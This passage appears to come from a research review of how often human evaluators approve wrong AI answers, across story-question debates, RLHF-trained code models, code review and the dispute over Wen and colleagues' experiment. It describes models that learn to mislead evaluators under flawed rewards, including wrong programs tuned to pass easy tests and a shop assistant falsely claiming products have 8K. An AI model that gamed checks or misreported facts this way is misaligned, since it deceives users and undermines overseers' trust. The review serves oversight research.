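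When judges saw arguments for both sides, they chose the wrong answer 20.4% of the time and abstained 6.8% of the time. When they saw only extracts from the passage, they chose the wrong answer 17.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so a written argument for the wrong answer did little to increase wrong answers here. Adding a round of counter-arguments made no real difference either.

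The judges' incentives mattered more. The researchers first set the scoring so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, and later raised this to 75%. Under the stricter scoring, judges who saw arguments raised their threshold, in signal detection terms, and abstained on about a quarter of the questions. They chose the wrong answer only 13.3% of the time, but their rate of right answers also fell, from 72.8% to 60.6%.

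Several differences could explain why 20.4% is so far below the 65% to 70% in the other experiment. The most obvious is that the judges saw the opposing case, which can supply evidence that a one-sided argument leaves out. The judges were also the better half of a group of 32, people had written the arguments, and the time limit was longer. The extra time may have mattered least, since the median judge in the pilot spent about two minutes with the passage after reading the arguments, though the limit was five.

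People can also get at missing evidence by questioning the model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) let them do this while answering timed questions about a story. The instructions advised participants to search the text for any verbatim quotation the assistant gave, in case it wasn't real. They also warned that after the assistant made one mistake, its later replies would often be consistent with that mistake, and suggested resetting the conversation. Wen and colleagues later described the same problems, invented quotations and consistent wrong arguments. By resetting the assistant, participants could check whether it gave the same answer again, which a single fixed argument doesn't allow.

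### Judges who never saw the story

Two studies used QuALITY for consultancy, in which an adviser argues for one answer and a judge decides whether it is right. Only the adviser had the story. Software marked the quotations that appeared in the text, so invented ones were easy to spot. In both studies, the adviser defended the wrong answer about half the time, and the judges knew that the adviser's answer might be wrong.

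Michael and colleagues recruited mainly students from New York University's debate team, who took turns as advisers and judges. Judges could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, but each extra round lowered their score slightly. When a human adviser defended the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. That rate comes from about 48 sessions, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way.

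GPT-4 was much worse at this. Judges accepted its answer only 13% of the time when it defended the wrong one, but they rejected its answer 26% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly told lie gives the judge strong evidence that the answer is wrong, whereas a judge who catches no lie may still doubt an honest adviser. They also think GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a weak advocate for wrong answers.

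Judges were right in 74% of sessions with human advisers overall, which implies that they accepted about 88% of the right answers. With a false acceptance rate of 40%, that gives a d′ (discrimination) of about 1.4 and a c (leniency) of about −0.5, where a negative c means that the judges were lenient. With GPT-4, d′ was about 1.8 and c was about 0.2, so the judges were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones and also stricter.

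*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger adviser. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. The 21 judges, who had all passed a screening, chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies.

That 22% includes cases where the judge rejected a right answer, but we can estimate how often judges accepted a wrong one. Suppose 50 out of 100 advisers defend the wrong answer and judges make 22 mistakes. If every mistake was accepting a wrong answer, judges accepted 22 of the 50 wrong answers, or 44%. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that ended in a mistake and found that in 74% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. That accounts for at least 16 of the 22 mistakes,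 or about 33% of the wrong answers. The false acceptance rate was therefore between about 33% and 44%.

Selecting the most persuasive of several arguments mildly optimises for approval without any training. Khan and colleagues varied how many versions the adviser chose from and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. As selection became stronger, advisers defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models after RLHF already argue well for right answers, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. Evidence from human judges is more limited than this evidence from a model judge, but consistent with it, since GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 persuaded people less than GPT-4-Turbo did.

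The verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected were also used to train the task-specific reward model in the experiment with Llama-2-7B. Those verdicts came from people who couldn't read the story, so the model may partly reward whatever convinces a reader who can't check.

| Study | Who argued for the wrong answer | What the judge had | How often the judge accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B before RLHF | Passage, 3 minutes | 41.0% and 46.7% |
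| Wen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B after RLHF | Passage, 3 minutes | 65.1% and 70.2% |
| Parrish and colleagues | Freelance writers | Passage, 5 minutes, and the case for the right answer | 20.4% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | No passage, verified quotations, own questions | 40% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No passage, verified quotations, own questions | 13% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 versions | No passage, verified quotations, three rounds | 33% to 44% (estimated) |

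Before RLHF, evaluators accepted Llama-2-7B's wrong answers about as often as judges accepted those of trained debaters. The rates after RLHF are much higher than any others in the table, which is surprising for such a small model, especially since its evaluators had the passage. The judging conditions probably explain this, rather than Llama-2-7B having become a better advocate than GPT-4-Turbo. Judges in the consultancy studies expected to be misled about half the time and could trust the verified quotations. The evaluators with three minutes had to check every quotation themselves and may have expected the model to be right more often than it was.

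The comparison also suggests that having the passage helps people little if they don't have time to read it. Judges who talked to human advisers saw, on average, less than 6% of the story, all of it chosen by the adviser, and still rejected 60% of the wrong answers. The studies used different judges and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would give the same people the same arguments with and without the passage.

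### Newer models

The models in the table all date from 2023, and later experiments with a single adviser mostly don't use QuALITY. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy was 61.4% before they heard from an AI adviser that was right half the time, and 60.0% afterwards. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no detectable change.

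These figures combine right and wrong advisers, so they don't give a false acceptance rate. They do show that the harm from wrong advice cancelled out any benefit from right advice.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cautions that some experiments of this kind force the adviser to defend an answer it would not have chosen, which can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. An adviser that is wrong half the time raises the overall error rate, but forcing it to defend wrong answers can lower the false acceptance rate, because a model may argue badly for an answer it would otherwise reject, as GPT-4 seems to have done. GPT-4's 13% may therefore be lower than the rate for its own mistakes. Llama-2-7B chose its own wrong answers, so its rates don't have this problem.

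## Competitive programming and other code

Wrong programs should be easier to catch than wrong answers about a long story, because an evaluator can run a program but has to search the story for evidence. In the programming half of their study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators did catch more of the wrong programs, at least until the researchers trained the model to pass simple tests.

### Ten evaluators with ten minutes per program

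The problems came from APPS. In one, Takahashi wants to learn several algorithms from books. Each book has a price and raises his understanding of each algorithm by a set amount. The program has to find the least he can spend to bring his understanding of every algorithm up to a target, or report that he can't reach it.

DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small openly available model, wrote the programs. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,148 correct solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated how their evaluators worked.

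In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest APPS tests for the problem. They ranked a test as simpler if more of the programs the model had written before this training passed it.

The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and the full set of tests was only 0.49, so people's approval tracked two easy tests more closely than it tracked correctness.

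This half of the study is only loosely RLHF, because no person rated programs during training. Instead, the model learned to satisfy a rule that imitates how people check programs when they have ten minutes.

Wen and colleagues hired 20 evaluators experienced in Python and kept ten of them after a practice round of ten programs. They dropped people whose verdicts read like ChatGPT's and people who were careless, for example by writing tests in the wrong input format and then blaming the program. The interface blocked copying, so nobody could paste a program into a chatbot, but evaluators could write tests and run the program on them. The ten who remained judged programs that the model wrote for 250 problems before and after its training, an average of at least 50 programs each.

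### More wrong programs approved, and no more right ones

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Evaluation error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the evaluation error rate by 14.4 points, while the share of programs that were right hardly changed. The method used for the story questions shows that, out of every 100 programs, evaluators approved (14.3 + 14.4)/2 ≈ 14 more wrong ones. The number of right programs they approved changed by (14.3 − 14.4)/2, which is almost zero.

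Before RLHF, evaluators accepted far fewer wrong programs than the 40% expected from random clicking on the confidence scale. They also accepted a smaller share than the evaluators of the story questions, who accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, close to what guessing would give.

As with the story questions, the false acceptance rates come from only about 100 problems. The measured rise was 18.3 points, but the true rise could be as small as 5 points or as large as 32.

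The evaluation error rate rose for nine of the ten evaluators. A paired t-test, which compares each evaluator with themselves, gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The direction of the effect has better support than its size. If each evaluator's error rate were equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more of the ten would move in the same direction only about 2% of the time. A t-test also depends on how large the changes are, so its weaker p-value suggests that training affected some evaluators much more than others. With only ten people, one unusual evaluator can noticeably change the result.

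The evaluators put in slightly more effort after training, spending 18 seconds longer on each program, writing slightly more tests and varying them more. They had little time to spare, since 558 seconds is 93% of the limit.

The programmers were also less sure of their verdicts than the people judging the story questions. After the model was trained, they accepted more wrong programs, and mostly gave the additional ones 75% confidence, whereas on the story questions more wrong answers got 100%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. A developer who collected confidence levels could at least have the 75% verdicts checked again.

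### How a wrong program passes a person's tests

A test is useful only if the evaluator knows the right output. With three books in the shop, Takahashi has eight possible combinations, and a person can work out the cheapest in a minute or two, but with ten books he has 1,024. An evaluator with ten minutes will therefore test with a small shop, and a program that fails only on larger shops will pass.

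Another problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Tickets cost 25 roubles, and each customer has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. A correct program can track the clerk's 25s and 50s. The problem allows queues of up to 100,000 people, but someone typing a test by hand will probably enter only a few, and a short queue offers few ways for the change to run out. After training, the model wrote a wrong program that passed all five tests written to check it.

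A program that is right on 90% of a problem's tests would pass four tests drawn at random from the set about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so even a fair sample often misses a rare fault. But the program that convinced an evaluator by passing four tests was right on only 26.8% of the full set, and would pass four random tests about 0.5% of the time (0.268⁴). That evaluator's tests must have been much easier than the average test in APPS. Easy tests also resemble each other, so once a program has passed one, passing three more is weak evidence that it is correct.

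Wen and colleagues describe several problems where the model was wrong both before and after training, but evaluators caught only the earlier program:

| APPS tests passed by the earlier program | APPS tests passed by the later program | How evaluators caught the earlier program | Evaluators' own tests that the later program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8% | It failed the first test | 4 of 4 |
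| 34.2% | 44.7% | It failed the first test | 3 of 3 |
| 58.1% | 32.6% | They saw that it missed a condition | 3 of 3 |
| 58.3% | 26.8% | They found the error in one function | All |

In the last two rows, people approved the later program even though it was further from correct than the earlier one. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the table can't show how common it is.

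The last two rows also show that evaluators found errors in some programs by reading them. In the bottom row, the earlier program kept its main logic in a short separate function, where the error was easy to find. The later program had no separate functions and used nested loops and conditions. Evaluators couldn't follow it, so they wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all.

Wrong programs written after training generally had fewer separate functions and higher cyclomatic complexity (a count of the independent paths through the code) than those written before. The reward can't have favoured unreadable code directly, since it depended only on the results of two tests. The programs may have needed more branches because they handled simple cases one by one instead of using a sound general method. Evaluators could no longer check the programs by reading them, which left only testing,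 the method the model had trained against.

Evaluators often began by scanning for lines that might fail on unusual inputs, such as code that reads past the end of a list. For the cinema queue, the earlier program looked up the banknotes of the previous two customers without first checking that there were two, and evaluators noticed. After training, the model made this kind of mistake less often, so its programs looked less suspicious at first glance, but they were no more likely to be correct.

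Each of these changes makes sense for a model trained to pass two easy tests. Training removes crashes on small inputs because they make a program fail those tests, but it leaves wrong answers for long queues because a program with that fault still passes. A reward that required programs to pass all the tests would treat both as failures. The next section covers what happened when the researchers tried that, and the dispute over whether faulty training prompts caused part of the effect.

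### Answers to programmers' questions

The evaluators of APPS programs had only the problem, the code and their own tests. Programmers at work can also search the web and read documentation. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) let participants do both in a small study of ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

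Kabir and colleagues checked 517 answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found errors in 52% of them. They also gave 12 participants, 11 of them students, 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. For each question, participants rated ChatGPT's answer and a human answer from Stack Overflow without being told which was which. They could run code and search the web, but they couldn't use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question.

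Participants failed to identify the wrong answers 39.34% of the time. This is close to a false acceptance rate, though participants rated correctness on a five-point scale instead of approving or rejecting each answer. If a rating of four or five counts as approval, someone rating at random would accept 40% of the wrong answers.

The study is too small to justify reporting the rate to two decimal places. Its 12 participants produced 56 pairs of ratings. If five in eight of those involved a wrong ChatGPT answer, the rate comes from about 35 judgements and has a margin of error of about 16 points. The time limit was also tight. Participants got through about five questions each, which left about four minutes to read a question, check two answers and fill in the ratings.

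Kabir and colleagues used a broader definition of wrong than the one used for APPS, marking an answer as incorrect if it contained any factual, conceptual, coding or terminological error. Of the wrong answers among the 517, 54% had conceptual errors, often because ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, and only 28% had errors in the code. In one case, a programmer asked why the file-upload area of a web page wasn't showing. ChatGPT suggested checking file paths, but the page needed an identifier on its upload field. Running the code is a poor check on an answer like that, because the code may work and still solve a different problem.

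All 12 participants tested code from at least one answer. Ten said they read the answers for flaws in the reasoning, and seven said they looked up unfamiliar terms. Seven cited ChatGPT's thorough, logical-sounding explanations as a reason they had missed errors, and six cited their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, but a study this small would detect only a strong one.

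Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on about 63% of the questions (five out of eight), so participants showed no sign of favouring its correct answers. Both kinds of answer had the same formatting, so formatting doesn't explain these preferences. Several participants said they liked ChatGPT's polite, textbook-like style.

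### Reviewers with fifty minutes

Longer reviews don't necessarily find the bugs either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers had contractors review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors came from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers for training, so their mistakes can feed directly into RLHF. They had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

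McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so that the location of every inserted bug was known. Different contractors then reviewed the code without help. Language models also reviewed it, including CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that the researchers had trained to criticise code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the people did. The researchers show the catch rates only in a chart.

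The contractors who planted the bugs could use a language model and were asked to check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. This should have put the models at a disadvantage, but they still did better than people.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the human reviewers' results, starting with the most important. The reviewers wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. More time would help only with some of this, because a reviewer who doesn't know how a library behaves can miss the fault however long they look.

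Subtracting these catch rates from 100% only approximates the false acceptance rate, because a reviewer who misses the planted bug may still reject the code for another reason. The planted bugs were also more severe and harder to find than the ones contractors had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output. Those caught bugs are a biased sample too, because they include only bugs that a person had noticed.

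Another part of the study comes closer to measuring approval. CriticGPT looked for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the criticism at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, 6% got a similarly low rating.

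The 24% is a share of only the approved answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it isn't a false acceptance rate. The gap between 24% and 6% is partly due to that selection, and probably also to errors that a second unaided person would miss just as the first did. Some of the 24% may be false alarms, since language models invented bugs more often than people did, and a confident false criticism can mislead a reviewer just as a confident wrong answer can.

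McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment on competition problems like those in APPS. Contractors saw two programs for the same problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and criticisms written by a language model didn't improve it significantly. The researchers had to generate many programs to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, so the difficulty came partly from selection, as it did for the story arguments that Khan and colleagues picked from 16 versions.

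### Assertions and explanations

Some researchers hope to save programmers from reading whole programs by having a model write short checks for them to review. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can judge such checks. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judged assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for short functions, taking about two minutes on each.

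Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, a false acceptance rate of about 51%. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 0.6 and c is about −0.3, so participants were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and somewhat inclined to accept both. The false acceptance rate is based on roughly 360 judgements of incorrect assertions, which makes it one of the better-supported figures for code, although the models are old.

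Participants did worst on an assertion about a function that returns the sorted, unique elements two lists share. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect version rejected it. The assertion fails when the first list repeats an element. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two 1s. The function's description included two worked examples, but neither repeats an element in the first list, so checking the assertion against them would not have revealed the error.

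Some assertions were much easier to check than others. For a function called match_parens, 82% of participants caught the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Only about 14 people judged each assertion, so these percentages are imprecise.

In a follow-up, ten developers talked through their reasoning on five functions each. Twelve of the 50 judgements involved intuition, and seven of those were wrong. When the developers rejected an assertion, they often worked through an input that would break it, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Without a suspicion, they had less reason to look for such an input. The same habit would help explain why programs with no obvious faults got past the APPS evaluators.

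Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. On average, they took 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one. *HiLDe* (2025) studied an assistant that shows programmers alternative ways of writing the code. Programmers wrote more secure code with it than with an ordinary assistant but were about equally confident with both. One participant reported high confidence after accepting security vulnerabilities from the ordinary assistant.

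Adding a plain-English comment to an assertion made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, even when the comment described the assertion exactly. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required led to lower accuracy than exact ones, but made participants more confident than they were with no comment. Years of experience didn't predict accuracy.

People who can't program can judge AI-generated code only by its explanation. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales professionals descriptions of data analyses by Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The first survey had ten participants. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay.

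Participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI had to find the effect of setting the price anywhere between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Noticing this takes no technical knowledge, and five of the ten participants did. In a second survey, eight of nine participants noticed a similar flaw when the analysis was described in separate steps. When each step also listed alternative methods, only four of nine did. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the study couldn't measure how often people would object to a sound one.

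### Wrong code and code that nobody wants to merge

Reviewers of real software may also reject working code because it is badly written and the project's maintainers would have to work with it. Such a rejection doesn't measure whether the reviewer can spot errors, and approving badly written code that works is not a false acceptance.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows that software maintainers would not merge many AI-written fixes that pass automated tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects that come with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and decided whether they would merge them, without knowing whether a fix came from a person or an AI. The newest systems were GPT-5 and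 Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. The adjustment matters because their standards were partly a matter of taste, and they also rejected about a third of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged.

METR sorted the rejections into poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the problem. Only the last two mean that the code was wrong. The Decoder reported that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. In these cases, a person caught a wrong program that the tests had accepted, the reverse of what happened with APPS. The reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also produced more fixes that passed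 the tests without solving the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

METR applies the term "false positive rate" to fixes that pass the tests, so its figure measures how reliable the tests are. In a smaller part of the study, maintainers reviewed 31 AI fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and judged a failing fix good enough for only one problem. If the tests are treated as correct, the maintainers' false acceptance rate is about 4%, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR counts that one case as an error in the tests.

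Even 19% is well below the 29.6% for APPS programs before training. The maintainers were strict and knew the software they were reviewing, the fixes were short (the human versions changed about 17 lines on average), and METR set no ten-minute limit. Also, nobody had trained these AI systems against a simulation of how the maintainers check code, as Wen and colleagues did for their student programmers.

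## Whether RLHF caused the rise

The false acceptance rates for story questions and programs could be accurate even if RLHF did not cause them. Whether these experiments show that ordinary RLHF makes models' wrong answers more convincing depends on how closely the training resembled what AI developers do.

Claims about causes need more evidence than claims about behaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position* about research on human-like AI failures, such as deception, and ask for control experiments that test simpler explanations. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and an AI judge still rated about 6% of its coherent responses as misaligned. A 6% rate after training on harmful material would therefore not show that the harmful material was the cause.

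### Training with a flawed reward and with a perfect one

Wen and colleagues set out to show that models trained with "standard, innocuous practices" learn to mislead people. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, by telling a model to deceive, training it on malicious examples or designing a reward that was easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues gave no such instructions or examples. They based one reward on Chatbot Arena votes, a widely accepted source of human feedback, and trained the models with an open-source library and a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Their reward for programs, which required a program to pass only two easy tests, comes closest to being easy to exploit.

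Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It picked out bad programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted, but it did little better than chance on the models from this experiment. They conclude that misleading behaviour that arises by accident can differ in kind from behaviour that is deliberately trained. A simpler explanation is that when a model has no internal representation of its error, the method has nothing to detect.

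Wen and colleagues' best evidence about the cause comes from repeating the training with a perfect reward. They rewarded the story model only for choosing the right option, and a programming model only when its program passed every APPS test. The models became right more often, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false acceptance rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards, though they show the sizes of the increases only in a chart.

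The programming half of this experiment is more informative than the story half. The story model's unrewarded arguments stayed unconvincing, so part of its improvement may come from weak writing. In the programming half, evaluators inspect the answer itself, so a reward for correct programs directly affects what they see. Evaluators of these programs became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

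The comparison also uses a small sample. Evaluators judged 160 questions for each task, and the starting model was wrong on about half of them. That leaves at most about 80 wrong answers per task, and a rate measured on 80 answers has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Even so, whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing probably depends on the reward, since the same algorithm had a much smaller effect when the reward tracked correctness. The experiment can't show whether the flaws in the original rewards are typical of the rewards developers use, which is the main point in dispute.

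### What the critics found in the code

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had meant to build on the experiment. They reran the code for the story questions with the general reward model, based on Chatbot Arena votes, and reproduced the original pattern: reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted their findings on 1 December 2025, and a version also appeared in ICLR Blogposts.

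If the right option is equally likely to be A or B, a model that always answers B is right half the time, regardless of the story. Its wrong answers are then closer to the arguments in a consultancy experiment, where the researchers assign the adviser a side, than to mistakes about the story. This weakens one advantage that the Llama-2-7B rates seemed to have over those for GPT-4, that the model had chosen its own wrong answers. However, the critics saw the 98% in their own runs, and the models that the human evaluators judged may have been less extreme.

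The critics traced the problem to the code, which gave the model only the opening of each story, about 480 tokens out of an average of 5,000, although Llama-2-7B can read 4,096. They then used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough to answer the question, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as insufficient. GPT-4o is not perfectly reliable at this, but it picked the right option from the full story more than 90% of the time.

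By these figures, a model that answered the remaining 12% or so of questions perfectly and guessed on the rest would be right only about 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5). The starting model was already at about 52%, so training had almost no room to improve it. Wen and colleagues, however, report that accuracy rose when they rewarded only correct answers. If they used the same shortened stories in that run, the gain was probably small, or the model used clues in the wording of the options.

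The reward models received even less information. They scored the question, the two options and the model's argument without any of the story, so they could not tell real quotations from invented ones and could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The made-up statistics about open-access journals, which convinced an evaluator, would not have lowered the model's reward in training.

The critics say the original paper mentions none of this, which is slightly unfair. A table in its appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the inputs to the model being trained, which did receive its opening, so a reader would probably have taken the list as shorthand.

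The faults on the programming side are milder. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which shortened about 30% of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length. A model that can't see the whole problem may add branches to cover cases it has to guess, and a length limit may favour dense code. Either could help explain why the programs became harder to read. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect on programs.

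### The rerun with the whole story

The critics then made several changes and repeated the run on story questions with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can read about 128,000 tokens. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original model answered first and argued for its answer afterwards. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's prompt to ask whether the answer was correct and to warn against trusting any quotation that software had failed to find in the story.

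They also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change to see what it contributed. They cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompts.

| | Original | Rerun | Rerun with the cuts restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Story the model saw | Opening only | All | Opening only |
| Story the reward model saw | None | All | None |
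| Order of output | Answer, then argument | Reasoning, then answer | Reasoning, then answer |
| Accuracy before training | About 52% | 49% | Not stated |
| Accuracy after training | About 50% | 72% | Little better than chance |

In the rerun, accuracy rose along with the reward, the opposite of the original result. The critics' training curve starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%. Guessing between two options would give 50% accuracy, so many early responses probably contained no readable answer. The critics describe a temporary rise in incomplete responses while the model learned the required format.

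In the ablation, the text was missing again and accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the text mattered. But the reward hacking, which the critics define as the reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This undercuts their statement that the hacking was entirely due to the missing text. Another change they had made, to either the model or the prompts, was enough to remove it. They did not test these changes separately, and argue that either explanation would show that the original result was fragile.

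The critics' definition of reward hacking also excludes the effect found with human evaluators. In the original experiment, accuracy hardly changed, and the false acceptance rate rose because the arguments became more convincing. A model stuck at 50% accuracy could learn to argue better without becoming less accurate, and the definition would not count this as reward hacking. Only human evaluators could detect it, and no human evaluators judged the answers from the rerun or the ablation.

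The critics argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. This is plausible but not certain, because a model that is right 72% of the time still gives some wrong answers, and its arguments for them may have become more convincing.

Suppose the false acceptance rate rose as much in the rerun as it did for the general reward model in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Of every 100 answers, evaluators would approve about 24 wrong ones before training (51 × 0.467) and about 20 afterwards (28 × 0.702). The wrong answers would be much harder to catch, but evaluators would approve fewer because there would be fewer of them. Judged by the number of wrong answers approved, the rerun would look like a success even if it had reproduced the whole effect on evaluators.

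The rerun covers one of the original study's three settings. The critics expect the task-specific reward model to have the same faults, since it also lacked the story, but they did not train a model with it, and they made only exploratory checks on the programming task. They blame limited computing power for these gaps, since each run needed eight A100 graphics processors for about three days. By the standard that Gupta and colleagues set in a paper Fluri helped to supervise, the rerun also changes too much at once to isolate a cause.

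### Whether the faults were realistic

Jiaxin Wen and co-authors denied that these features were bugs. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that although the leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, many others can't.

This justifies some shortening, but not cutting stories to about 480 tokens when the model could read more than eight times as much. What the developer would notice also matters. Someone who trained a model to answer questions about documents and saw it stuck at 50% on two-option questions would probably look for a fault. But a developer who tracked only the approval rate would see it rise and might not look, and Wen and colleagues were worried about that kind of developer.

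Wen and colleagues argued that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real supervision, because hurried people can't check a long text either. They also pointed out that the task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts from human judges in the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, who had not seen the whole story.

Those judges could at least see which quotations were real, though, and some could question the adviser or hear the opposing case. The evaluators in the main experiment had the passage for three minutes, long enough to look up a quotation. A reward model would need some way of checking quotations to imitate either group. The argument fits the Chatbot Arena votes even less well, because those voters wrote the prompts themselves, while the reward model trained on their votes had to score answers about a story it never received.

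The researchers also said the flaws were part of the design. They compared the experiment to a model organism, which in AI safety means a model that researchers build with a known fault to study it, and stressed that they had never prompted or rewarded deception of people. On this reading, the experiment is useful evidence of how a reward that doesn't detect errors affects a model. But the paper presents its training as a standard pipeline, and many readers would take it as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The experiment can't show how often developers make the same mistakes.

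The critics' position has a gap too. They argue that a developer would want to give the reward model enough information. That is easy when the answer is in a document that fits into the prompt, but much harder when the truth depends on information that neither the rater nor the reward model has, such as whether a cited court case exists. A developer can't always fix this by supplying more text.

The critics accept that optimising for user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. Their doubts are about feedback from annotators, whom developers recruit to rate answers. Chatbot Arena votes are hard to classify, because they come from anonymous users but developers train on them much as they would on annotators' ratings.

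### A model that had the facts and misreported them

If the original effect occurs only when the model can't know the answer, a model with all the facts should not learn to mislead. Two related studies from Princeton and Berkeley tested something close to this. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as shop assistants. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the feedback, so no humans took part in the training.

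During training, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the true value of their purchases fell. The researchers scored the outcome as −1 if the purchase lacked what the customer had asked for and 0 if the customer bought nothing, and the average ended up below zero. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The trained assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had it, although none did.

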